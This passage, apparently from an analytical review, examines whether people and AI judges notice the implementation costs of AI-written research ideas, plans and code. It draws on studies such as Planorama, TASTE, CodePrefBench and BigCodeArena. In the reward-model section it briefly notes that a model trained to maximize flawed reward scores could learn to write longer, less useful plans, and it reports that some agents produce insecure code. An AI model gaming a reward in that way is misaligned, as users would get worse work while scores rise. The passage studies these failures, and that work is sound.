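Other changes involved costs that no reader could have found in the text. One AI idea relied on test material from a dataset that didn't exist. Another named two datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed, and a third included a comparison method that can't be used on models whose internals aren't public. Someone had to discover each problem and work around it. But the researchers made almost as many changes to the average human idea (2.9) as to the average AI idea (3.1), so the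 number of changes gives no sign that the AI ideas needed much more repair.

Researchers spent an average of 94 hours executing each AI idea and 113 hours executing each human idea. Some of this difference may be chance, and the researchers with AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better. They had also dropped the most expensive evaluations, so the cost of executing the AI ideas as written is unknown.

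### Why the AI ideas fell further

Most of the fall in scores seems to come from expected benefits that didn't appear. First-stage reviewers often scored an idea as if it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", while admitting that the method might be useless. Scoring this way inflates the score of a risky idea more than that of a safe one. These reviewers had described the human ideas as closer to existing techniques, and one said of such an idea that it wouldn't be groundbreaking "but it will probably work". If the AI ideas were riskier, their scores had further to fall once reviewers saw the results. After execution, a reviewer gave the AI idea Empathetic Cascading Networks a low overall score because it did not clearly beat simply asking the model to be empathetic.

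The change of reviewers and forms probably accounts for some of the fall in both groups' scores. Reviewers rated how effective a method was likely to be on the first form, and how effective it had been on the second. A finished paper also gives reviewers more to criticize, which could be why the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points while their other scores stayed the same. But reviewers applied the same form and standards to both groups, so a general increase in strictness doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost 1.35 points more.

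Worse execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. Carrying out an idea tests the skill of the person doing it as well as the idea, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, but here reviewers gave the code an average of 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. They also rated the AI and human projects as almost equally faithful to the original proposals.

Of the 23 people who didn't finish their projects, 22 gave personal reasons. The other had received an idea so vague that they would have had to invent the details of the method, and the organizers stopped that project and excluded it. This was probably the study's clearest case of hidden implementation work, but none of the averages include it. Some of the people who gave personal reasons may also have been stuck on difficult ideas. If so, the finished projects were easier than the typical one, and the study understates the work needed to carry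 out such ideas.

#### Could selection explain the gap?

The simplest form of the selection effect, in which options chosen for their high ratings disappoint, can't explain the gap because the organizers assigned ideas at random, without using the reviewers' scores.

However, the AI ideas had already been filtered. Claude generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, and only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Claude then compared these in pairs, and the winners became the AI entries. The human experts submitted one idea each. Most of them thought of it on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. If the same superficial qualities raise both Claude's ratings and the reviewers', Claude would have selected ideas that the reviewers also overrate.

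There is some evidence that Claude and the reviewers did not favor the same ideas. When Si and colleagues tested Claude's pairwise ranking on the ideas in the study, it matched the reviewers' division into good and bad ideas 53% of the time, barely better than chance. But Claude or Si had already approved nearly all the AI ideas in that test, so the test might not detect a preference that Claude shared with the reviewers and had already applied when it discarded the other ideas.

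Chance could also have affected which ideas were executed. The 24 executed AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The 19 executed human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for the full set. Unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean), so part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores might have happened whatever the experiments showed.

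The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much regression to the mean contributed. If the executed ideas' first scores differed from those of the full sets only by luck, the full-set averages are better starting points. Using them shrinks the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness from 1.83 points to between 1.04 and 1.13, depending on the set of AI ideas, and the extra fall in the overall score from 1.35 to between 0.70 and 1.19. Regression to the mean could therefore account for a good part of the gap, perhaps as much as two-fifths for effectiveness, but not all of it. This is likely an overestimate, because some of the executed ideas presumably deserved their high scores.

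#### How much of the fall concerns cost?

Implementation costs probably explain only a small part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The second-stage reviewers never scored feasibility, and the scores they gave are mainly about what the projects achieved. Even if cost caused the entire fall in the six trimmed ideas' overall scores, it would account for less than a quarter of the AI ideas' total fall, and those six fell no further than the others. Later papers sometimes describe the result differently. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), for instance, reports that AI ideas lose the most after implementation on "feasibility-related dimensions", which the Stanford study could not have found without a second-stage feasibility score.

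The study is therefore good evidence that experts overrate AI proposals they see only on paper, but weak evidence that they do so by neglecting costs. Misjudging benefits still matters for anyone deciding what to fund. If a method turns out no better than existing ones, the 94 hours spent on it are largely wasted, even if the reviewer predicted the time exactly.

Si and colleagues released their data, so someone could check whether the ideas with low feasibility scores were the ones that needed trimming. If they were, reviewers foresaw the implementation costs but gave them little weight in the overall score. If low feasibility scores didn't predict which ideas needed trimming, reviewers probably can't recognize those costs in a proposal.

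The AI ideas also came from a model now more than two years old. Newer models may be better at designing experiments that a small team has the resources to run, so the difference between human and AI ideas may have changed considerably. The weak correlation between scores before and after execution is less likely to depend on the model, because it appeared for the human ideas too.

### Newer models and untested proposals

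Because executing ideas is so expensive, Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict which ones will work. Several papers from 2026 examine how well people or models judge proposals that nobody has carried out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asked six models to propose research using only the literature available in 2025, then compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the published papers, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

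The experts in *IdeaTaste* seem harder to impress than the reviewers in the earlier Stanford study, who expected the AI ideas to be at least as effective as the human ones. But the *IdeaTaste* experts compared AI proposals with work that had already been carried out and passed peer review, while the Stanford reviewers compared AI ideas with human ideas that most contributors had just thought of. Nobody carried out the AI proposals in *IdeaTaste*, so it's also unclear whether the experts were right about them.

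Models that judge proposals may favor novelty, as the reviewers did. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a study called HindSight, which found that ideas a language model rates as more novel are less likely to match later research. The lack of a match is weaker evidence against an idea than a failed experiment, since researchers can overlook a good idea, but the result is consistent with the finding about unusual proposals in *IdeaTaste*.

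Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, studied what a judge can learn from the final text of an idea. They used 26 pairs, each with an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the texts rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and letting the judge look things up did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas. But the authors had usually revised their ideas because of something they learned from an experiment or a paper, and the final text leaves most of that out, so a judge may not know that a clumsy-looking step is there because a more elegant one failed.

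#### Refining ideas before anyone tries them

Making a proposal more specific before work starts would be an easier way to avoid bad surprises. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, tested this with a small language model that generated 16 ideas on each of ten topics. Each refined idea was supposed to name its data, comparison methods, measures of success, required resources and possible ways to fail. The scoring rubric also covered these things, including whether the project depended on human subjects, which was the problem with the six trimmed ideas at Stanford.

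None of the raw ideas, including those the model selected by reranking, scored high enough to count as strong. Refining every idea in the final portfolio produced an average of 21.8 strong, distinct ideas per run. Refining only four per topic, chosen to be promising and different from one another, produced 23.7 and used about 9% less computation.

This doesn't show that the refined ideas would cost less or work better. The same small model wrote, refined and scored them, and it may have given higher scores to longer, more detailed text. Judges from other model families also preferred the refined versions in a check on 72 ideas, but they too judged only the text. Zhang says such scores are no substitute for carrying out the ideas. Refinement could still help raters by making hidden costs visible, provided that the model gets the costs right. If it invents a plausible budget, raters may be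 worse off than with no budget.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether models can spot flawed methods before anyone spends time or computing power on them. It contains 1,099 real research proposals, with labels derived from peer reviews. Experts also judged 327 of them from the proposal alone. Readers can compare these judgments with the reviewers' conclusions, though those conclusions are still opinions and don't include the resources the work required.

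#### TASTE and the costs that raters were told to excuse

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each set of three went to four of the researchers, who scored the proposals alone and then again after discussing them with a partner.

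When researchers working alone preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final test keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For these, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

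The recorded discussions partly explain why experts disagree. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21% they weighted or combined importance, novelty and tractability (how practical the work is) differently, which suggests that λ varies between experts as well as between occasions. In 17% of cases one expert had misread the proposal. The experts had about six minutes for each proposal when working alone, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

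An earlier trial supports this. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. From this and other feedback, they conclude that researchers who spend up to half an hour on a review can find the best AI proposals comparable to human ones. They attribute this partly to the proposals' real quality and partly to the limits of quick review.

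The TASTE instructions described a project with two researchers, four months and a monthly computing budget, but proposals did not have to fit those limits perfectly because someone would adjust the scope later. Raters were also not supposed to penalize a poor choice of model or dataset, which the people doing the work could fix. A rater who ignored such costs was therefore following instructions, and a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would ignore them too.

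This advice is often sensible. In many of the Stanford projects, researchers changed datasets and models without altering the main idea, and rejecting a good proposal over an afternoon's fix would be wasteful. But the advice works only if a cheaper version keeps most of the original's appeal. In Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, the part that was too expensive was much of what had excited the reviewer, and a rater who excuses its cost is giving credit for work that may never be done.

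## Plans that users preferred and plans that helped them

Research ideas are slow to carry out, but a plan for answering a trivia question takes little more than a minute to follow. Researchers can therefore test hundreds of these plans on people who have already said which ones they prefer. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using an interface called Planorama. Their raters had to follow the plans themselves, unlike paid annotators or the reviewers at Stanford.

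### How the study worked

The researchers collected 150 math word problems and 150 trivia questions, all requiring several steps to answer. Four language models from 2024 wrote 600 plans between them, two for each question. A typical plan had three short steps, such as "Find the performer of the song Wrecking Ball". The models were told not to reveal any answers along the way.

The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. They saw a question with two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the two plans at random, whichever they had picked, and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for the math and a Wikipedia search for the trivia. They made 5,584 comparisons and followed plans 4,388 times. A third of the users never compared plans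 and did about as well as the others, so comparing plans doesn't seem to have affected performance.

A helpful plan should produce right answers quickly, but raw averages can mislead. Only eight or nine people followed each plan, and nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. If several strong solvers happened to get the same plan, it would look better than it was. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the skill of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its standard form,

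P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when the user follows that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with skill set against difficulty instead of one output's score against another's.

A second equation predicts that people take longer when β is high relative to their skill. It uses only attempts that ended in a correct answer, since a long failed attempt could mean either confusion or persistence. Both equations use the same β, so each plan gets a single score. The two plans in a pair address the same question, so the one with the lower β is more helpful.

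### Preferences barely predicted what helped

The plan that most users preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With 150 questions of each kind, luck could easily move these figures by eight points in either direction, so users may have done no better than guessing or slightly better.

The helpfulness scores are noisy too, which pulls the agreement towards 50%. If the scores were wrong about which plan was better in three out of ten pairs, for reasons unrelated to what users liked, the true agreement would be about 55% in math and 64% in trivia. Some pairs may not have had a better plan. Balepur and colleagues report clear differences in accuracy and time between the better and worse plans in each pair, but they sorted the plans by their results, which creates a gap even between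 identical plans. If nine people follow each of two plans and everyone has an 85% chance of success, the plan with the higher success rate will be ahead by about 13 percentage points on average.

Another of their analyses avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing which plan was better. Planorama assigned plans at random, so users sometimes got the plan they had picked and sometimes the one they had rejected. They were about as accurate and fast either way. This also makes it unlikely that each user picked the plan that worked better for them and that these individual differences canceled out in the majority vote.

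Users may not have tried very hard to choose well. Their choice had no effect on which plan they received, and the $50 bonuses went to the fastest and most accurate solvers, not the best judges of plans. But paid annotators have no more reason to choose carefully than these users did.

Earlier studies found similar gaps. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), students learned vocabulary using flashcards with AI-written memory aids. When they compared two aids for the same word, they preferred the one that led to faster learning in only 41% of 59 pairs. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) found that programmers worked faster with a larger coding model than with a smaller one from the same family, but accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. The difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance.

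### Users did respond to visible effort

Users preferred shorter plans, whereas if they had simply neglected costs, they would have been indifferent to how much work a plan seemed to involve. In regressions by Balepur and colleagues relating each plan's share of the votes to its features, an extra step reduced a plan's margin over the other plan by about 12 percentage points in math and 8 in trivia. Users also preferred plans with fewer words per step.

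This was partly good judgment. In trivia, plans with fewer steps and shorter steps were more helpful. In math, neither feature had a detectable effect on the combined score, but users had some idea which plan would be quicker, though not which would lead them to a wrong answer. When the researchers compared the math plans on time alone, users' preferences matched the faster plan 61.3% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck. On accuracy alone, they matched the better plan 49.7% of the time. The corresponding figures for trivia were 56.3% and 53.0%.

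### Failures that appeared only in use

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues read all of these to find out why. One trivia question asked for the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. The plan that users preferred used a single search. The other plan used two smaller searches, presumably one for the sport and one for where it began. Everyone who followed the two-search plan got the right answer. At least one person with the one-search plan ended up on an irrelevant page called "Super Smash".

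Users could see that the longer plan needed an extra search, but without trying the search tool they couldn't know how often the shorter plan's search would land on the wrong page. For illustration, suppose a search takes 20 seconds, and noticing and repairing a failed one takes another 60. The shorter plan saves 20 seconds when its search works, so it is faster on average only if that search fails less than one time in three, assuming the two smaller searches in the longer plan always work.

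In one math problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in every game, and users had to find how many three-point shots she made per game. Most users preferred a plan that used season totals. Subtracting 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots leaves 135 points, which is 45 three-point shots, or three per game. The other plan first divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 and 10 leaves 9 points, or three shots. Only 30% of users who followed the first plan were right on their first try, compared with 100% for the second.

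Balepur and colleagues think that users chose the first plan because adding up before dividing is familiar advice. That may explain the preference, but the errors may have a simpler cause, which is that the plan, as they describe it, leaves out the step of turning points into shots. It finds the points from three-point shots and divides by the number of games, so anyone who follows it exactly gets 135 ÷ 15 = 9. The researchers' printed calculation skips the same step and gives 45 where the subtraction comes to 135. If the plan had this gap, it looked complete to most of the people who compared it with the alternative, and they would have found the problem only by working through the numbers.

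In another math pair, every user preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a needless instruction to round the result. Rounding would have taken a second or two, but the extra step may have put users off, and they may have missed the error that made the other plan useless.

Balepur and colleagues also had an AI agent follow all the plans, using a version of GPT-4o with access to the calculator and search tool. They then examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent at the least helpful plans. Usually the step was correct, but whoever was following it made a mistake. For example, one step told users to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and someone counted six letters instead of seven. Checking that a plan is correct would not show how easily people make mistakes when following it.

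These cases mostly support the explanation that raters don't perceive the cost. Both plans in a pair aim at the same answer, so they differ only in time and risk of error. The benefits therefore cancel out in the formula from the first section, and any rater who gives cost a positive weight λ should prefer the plan that seems to have the lower cost. A low λ would weaken that preference but not reverse it. Users could still have noticed the risk of error and cared about it less than about speed. The study didn't collect their estimates of either, so it can't rule this out, but it's hard to see how they could have noticed that a search would lead to "Super Smash".

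### What reward models preferred

Balepur and colleagues gave the same pairs of plans to six reward models that had scored well on a standard test, and asked GPT-4o which plan in each pair would help a person more. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the plan users preferred, and the percentage in which it chose the plan that helped them.

| Judge | Math: preferred | Math: helpful | Trivia: preferred | Trivia: helpful |
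|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | – | 52.0 | – | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 56.3 |
| QRM | 60.0 | 56.0 | 65.7 | 51.3 |
| GRM | 53.3 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 51.3 |
| Skywork | 66.7 | 51.3 | 66.3 | 53.3 |
| Nemotron | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 50.7 |
| InternLM2 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 52.7 |
| ArmoRM | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 52.0 |

In trivia, all six reward models matched users' preferences more often than they matched what helped users, by 8 to 14 percentage points, as expected of models trained to predict people's choices. The math results were much less clear, with only QRM and Skywork showing the same pattern. InternLM2 and ArmoRM tied, and GRM and Nemotron were slightly better at picking the helpful plan. The models averaged 58% for preferences and 56% for helpfulness in math, compared with 63% and 52% in trivia. They also agreed with one another on roughly three-quarters or more of the pairs,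 so their similar results are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

GPT-4o and the users chose the same plan about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that users' preferences weren't purely random. Something in the plans appealed to both, but it had little to do with which plan worked. In trivia, it may have been the wording, since users and models both favored plans that repeated words from the question. This repetition had no clear effect on helpfulness.

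In trivia, the models (GPT-4o and the six reward models taken together) preferred plans with more steps, whereas users preferred plans with fewer steps, which also helped them more. So these reward models didn't capture users' sensible dislike of visible effort. A model trained to maximize their scores could learn to write plans that are longer than users want and less useful.

The reward models did even worse at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent. The plan they scored higher was the right one only 35% to 43% of the time, so a developer would have done better to give that agent the lower-scoring plans.

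### Longer tasks and lasting costs

Each of these tasks lasted at most three minutes and had an answer that a program could check. Users had nothing to maintain afterward, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The researchers had also told the models to write plans that were as fast as possible, so users never faced a choice like the food bank's, between a spreadsheet and a forecasting system that is harder to implement but could also bring larger benefits. Planorama therefore does not estimate how people weigh a plan's benefits against its implementation costs.

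The models that wrote the plans and the reward models that judged them are also about two years old. Current models can probably answer most of these questions directly, and newer reward models may be better at judging plans. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests reward models on longer records of AI agents using tools, but its labels reflect criteria such as planning quality and error recovery. It doesn't test which plans help people who follow them.

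A study of more serious plans comes closer to measuring how much raters weigh lasting costs. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked 230 people with programming skills to compare AI-written plans for repairing damage that an AI agent had done, such as a privacy breach. The annotators scored each plan on eight qualities and then chose the one they would want the agent to carry out, which produced 1,130 comparisons. If two plans were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, a one-point lead in speed on a five-point scale would raise the faster plan's chance to about 56%. A higher score for thoroughness than the competing plan counted against a plan. Avoiding new harms had no detectable effect on the choice, and neither did long-term resolution, which covered preventing a recurrence and keeping the solution maintainable.

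Unlike Planorama's users, these raters had scored the lasting qualities themselves, so they can't have overlooked them completely, and this looks like underweighting. In an earlier round, one annotator dismissed a plan as "good for later, but it's mostly paperwork". But the scenarios described harm that had already happened, and putting speed first is often right in an emergency. The estimated weights are also doubtful, because a plan's likelihood of success had no detectable effect either, and people surely care whether a plan will work. The eight qualities probably overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. Annotators who judged the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance.

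Li and colleagues then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to pick the best of ten plans for an agent to carry out. People who watched videos of the results preferred this agent to one without the selection step about 67% of the time, so ratings of written plans may help predict how the plans turn out. Part of the improvement could have come from writing ten plans before acting, which the other agent didn't do. The videos also showed only the repair, so viewers couldn't tell whether it was still holding a month later.

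## Code judged by developers who will not maintain it

A program written in an afternoon may be used for years, but the people who rate it rarely have to repair it, pay to run it or deal with a security breach. Researchers can still measure some of these costs in advance, by counting the instructions a program executes or scanning it for known security flaws, and then check whether developers notice those costs.

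### Finding a flaw when asked to look for it

In October 2024, an Amazon-led team (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*) built CodePrefBench, a collection of code pairs in which one program is known to be better in a particular respect. In 660 pairs, a program written by a person passes an extensive set of tests and one written by a model fails them. In another 352, both programs are correct, but one executes fewer processor instructions on a demanding input. The last 207 pairs concern security. Each contains a program flagged by a static analyzer, which scans code for dangerous patterns without running it, and GPT-4o's rewrite of that program. The researchers ran the analyzer on the rewrite to confirm that the flaw was gone.

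Eighteen software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, compared the programs. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. They knew whether to judge correctness, efficiency or security. A tie earned half a point, so guessing would score about 50%. The table breaks the developers' scores down into right, tied and wrong verdicts, and also gives the best score by any language model in the study.

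| Property | Right (%) | Tied (%) | Wrong (%) | Developers' score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Efficiency | 69.6 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Security | 22.7 | 73.9 | 3.4 | 59.7 | 99.5 |

The developers picked the safer program in 47 of the 207 security pairs and the vulnerable one in 7, and the other 153 ended in a tie. When comparing efficiency, by contrast, they usually believed that one program was faster, but in about a fifth of the pairs they chose the slower one.

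One of the security pairs they got wrong shows why such flaws are easy to miss. Both programs look up a running process by its number, and both work when given an ordinary process number. But one passes the input through the operating system's command shell, so an attacker who enters a command instead of a number could delete files. The other passes the input directly to the lookup tool, which treats it only as text. All three developers preferred the dangerous version.

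The developers don't seem to have scored low on security because they rushed. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, or 23.4 minutes for all three, and they took longer over security and efficiency (about 9 minutes) than over correctness (6.8 minutes). Nobody reported low confidence in any category, and they were "very" confident more often about security (19.2% of the time) than about efficiency (11.3%), even though they scored much higher on efficiency. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues that found something similar among people writing code. Those who used an AI assistant wrote less secure programs but were more likely to believe that their programs were secure.

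These results support the explanation that raters don't perceive the cost. The developers only had to say which program was more secure, so someone who cared very little about security could have scored 100% by recognizing the flaws. The score therefore measures how well developers detect security problems, not how much weight (λ) they would give a detected problem in a program they otherwise liked.

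Some of the ties may have been reasonable, because a static analyzer flags patterns that can be harmless in context. In one pair, one program uses SHA-1, an outdated method for computing a file's digital fingerprint, and the other uses its safer successor, SHA-256. The difference is serious if an attacker might forge a document but hardly matters if the program only looks for duplicate photos. Still, it's unlikely that three-quarters of the flaws were harmless, and in the shell example the developers preferred the wrong program.

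Most of the larger language models scored between 94% and 99.5% on security from the same programs, so a reader who knew what to look for could find the evidence in the code. The models may have been responding partly to style, since GPT-4o had written every safe version. Even so, the developers missed the vulnerabilities in these pairs because they lacked specialist knowledge, and a security expert could have found them without running the code.

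Ordinary raters also have to think of security without being asked. Liu and colleagues tested models under this condition by deleting the instruction that named the property to judge. One model's security score fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the developers, but people seem unlikely to raise security themselves. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real requests to ChatGPT for code and found that users asked few questions about the code's security.

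Liu and colleagues also gave the developers pairs of programs for 309 tasks and asked which they would use, without naming a property to judge by. Only 145 pairs produced a preference without conflict among the three developers. No test or analyzer established which of these programs was safer or more efficient, so the choices can't show whether developers give up safety or efficiency for something they like better.

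### Learning from revisions instead of raters

The same project also tried to train judges without human ratings, using a method called CodeFavor. It relies on the fact that software usually improves as people revise it. The first set of preference pairs came from about 22,000 recorded changes to Python programs. For each change, a large language model explained what was different, discarded the change if it brought no clear improvement, and otherwise turned the old and new versions into a preference pair with a stated criterion. In one example, a programmer had replaced file types written as text with constants defined in a single place. The language model judged that this made the code easier to maintain, so the new version became the preferred answer. The second set paired a small model's programs with a larger model's corrections of them.

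Small models trained on these pairs averaged between 74% and 78% across the three properties, compared with 73.2% for the developers, whose shortfall was mostly in security. Training on revisions is an appealing way to account for maintenance costs, because a revision often reflects something a programmer learned from working with the code. However, CodeFavor uses only part of that information, since a language model decided whether each revision was an improvement and nobody checked whether the new version saved any work later.

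In CodeFavor, Liu and colleagues normally removed comments, the notes for human readers that don't affect what a program does. When they put the comments back, two of their models became worse at telling correct code from faulty code, with scores falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that a model's comments can make its faulty code seem correct. If human raters react the same way, they could judge a program to be robust and easy to maintain because its comments describe it that way, even when it is neither.

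### Voting after running the code

Most people find it hard to predict what a long program will do by reading it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets them run it before judging it. The website extends Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. A visitor to BigCodeArena asks for a program, such as a web page or a game, and the site runs both models' attempts. It shows the results side by side once both have finished, so that a faster model doesn't gain an advantage. The visitor can click through the results, edit the code and ask for changes before choosing a winner or declaring a tie.

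The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months of 2025. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the visitor had made at least two requests and the code had run. Voters could also say which program was more efficient or more maintainable, but this was optional, and the researchers ranked the models by the overall vote. If people often named one program as more maintainable and then voted for the other overall, it would suggest maintainability carries little weight even with raters who have just thought about it.

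To check the overall votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of the conversations again. They had to run all the code and try the results, with a limit of ten minutes per vote. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. This is far better than the agreement between AI safety researchers who scored proposals on paper for TASTE. People who have seen two programs run evidently reach similar conclusions about which is better. But the experts had the same kind of evidence as the voters, so both would miss a problem that appears after a month of use.

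#### AI judges with and without the results

Zhuo and colleagues also used the votes to test AI judges, in a benchmark they call BigCodeReward. Fifteen models predicted whether voters had preferred the first program, the second or neither, once from the code alone and once with error messages, printed output and screenshots added. Thirteen improved when they could see these results, by about five percentage points on average. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 58.7% to 66.2%. The improvement was especially large for diagrams, where a screenshot shows nearly everything a voter would have looked at. The other two models, both from the InternVL3 family, got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, apparently because they handled the additional images and text badly.

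Since the voters had seen the programs run, these gains show that execution results help a judge predict what people like after a trial, but not that the judge has become better at estimating implementation costs. The judges' instructions mentioned efficiency and maintainability but made complete and accurate implementation of the requested features the most critical factor. A judge that followed them would choose a tangled program with every feature over a tidy one missing a minor feature. That may be a fair way to predict votes, but it would be a poor way to choose software that someone has to maintain.

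### What a short trial can't reveal

A rater who runs a program once learns a lot about its benefits, including whether it starts, whether the buttons work, whether the answer is right for the example they tried and whether they like how it looks. They may also discover some of the work needed to get it running, such as adding a missing component or fixing an error.

Of 5,557 recorded sessions with interactive programs on BigCodeArena, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In one conversation that Zhuo and colleagues describe, a visitor asked for an event planner, entered a test event with a date and a video link, and checked that the form accepted it. The visitor then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and exciting colors. Checking the form and the page's appearance is sensible in a demonstration, but it doesn't show what happens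 when two people edit the same event or when the video service changes its links.

A rater can easily miss rare failures in a short trial. Suppose the food bank's forecasting system produces a badly wrong order once in every hundred uses. A rater who tries it five times has about a 5% chance of seeing one, while staff who use it 20 times a week will see one about every five weeks. More trials would help catch these failures, but they wouldn't reveal the seven hours of weekly repairs, because the rater has only files in the suppliers' current formats.

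More trials also help little with security, because an attacker deliberately enters something that no ordinary user would. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that imports documents from compressed archives, which can handle every normal archive correctly and still let a specially made one write files where it shouldn't. They gave six leading AI agents 450 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the software worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced a program that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks.

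A rater who checked only whether these programs worked would therefore have approved many vulnerable ones. The proportion is probably lower in everyday code, because Wu and colleagues chose places where a real project had gone wrong and favored harder cases. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) similarly reports exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked.

Raters can sometimes learn more from reading code than from running it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that models occasionally wrote insecure code and labelled it in a comment as highly insecure for a real application. A rater who opened the file could see this warning, but one who only tried the finished program would not. Letting raters run code clearly helps them judge whether it works, but it could make them worse at noticing such implementation costs if it leads them to stop reading.

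Running the code doesn't settle every comparison of benefits either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalyzed the BigCodeArena votes and found that 41% of model pairs were within ten percentage points of an even split. It suggests that people also care about readability, maintainability and efficiency, which execution doesn't fully capture. That could partly explain the close votes, but two models that write equally good programs would also produce an even split.

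### When experts can see the difference

The CodePrefBench developers mostly failed to see a difference in security. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (May 2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues avoided this difficulty by telling experts exactly how two programs differed. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with both programs in a pair solving the same problem. The programs in a pair differ in how many comments they contain, how much they are divided into small reusable parts (modularity), how quickly their running time and memory use grow with input size (complexity), or how easy they are to read. All four properties can affect the cost of keeping software running, although the study didn't test maintainability or security directly.

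The researchers hired 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds, all of whom had first passed a test on recognizing these differences. Three of them rated each pair of programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), according to which they would choose in their daily work. A label stated how the programs differed, such as minimal versus extensive commenting.

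The experts disagreed a great deal. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with an expected 1.94 if they had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random. The average difference was 1.93 for comments, about the same as random, and 1.49 for readability. The experts spent about 40 seconds on each pair, so some of the disagreement probably reflects hurried answers. But much of it may be genuine. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, respondents said that the right choice on each property depends on the project and the company's requirements, and the raters knew nothing about either.

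This is a different problem from the one in CodePrefBench. The experts could see the relevant difference, so they must have valued it differently or imagined different circumstances. For example, extensive comments help someone who inherits a program in three years but are a nuisance to someone who will delete it tomorrow. The study suggests that λ varies widely between raters when nobody tells them how long the code will be used. It can't show that λ is too low on average, because Mokhova and colleagues chose properties for which neither option is correct in general.

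When experts had only a slight preference, the researchers asked some of them for a reason, and maintenance came up unprompted. One favored a short version of a standard algorithm because the alternative was "more verbose and harder to maintain". Another chose the more efficient of two programs while acknowledging that it probably wouldn't be used many times. So at least some developers consider future upkeep or efficiency in code they will never have to maintain, and the second may even have given efficiency too much weight. Maintainers, who decide what enters a project and then live with the result, at least know how the code will be used.

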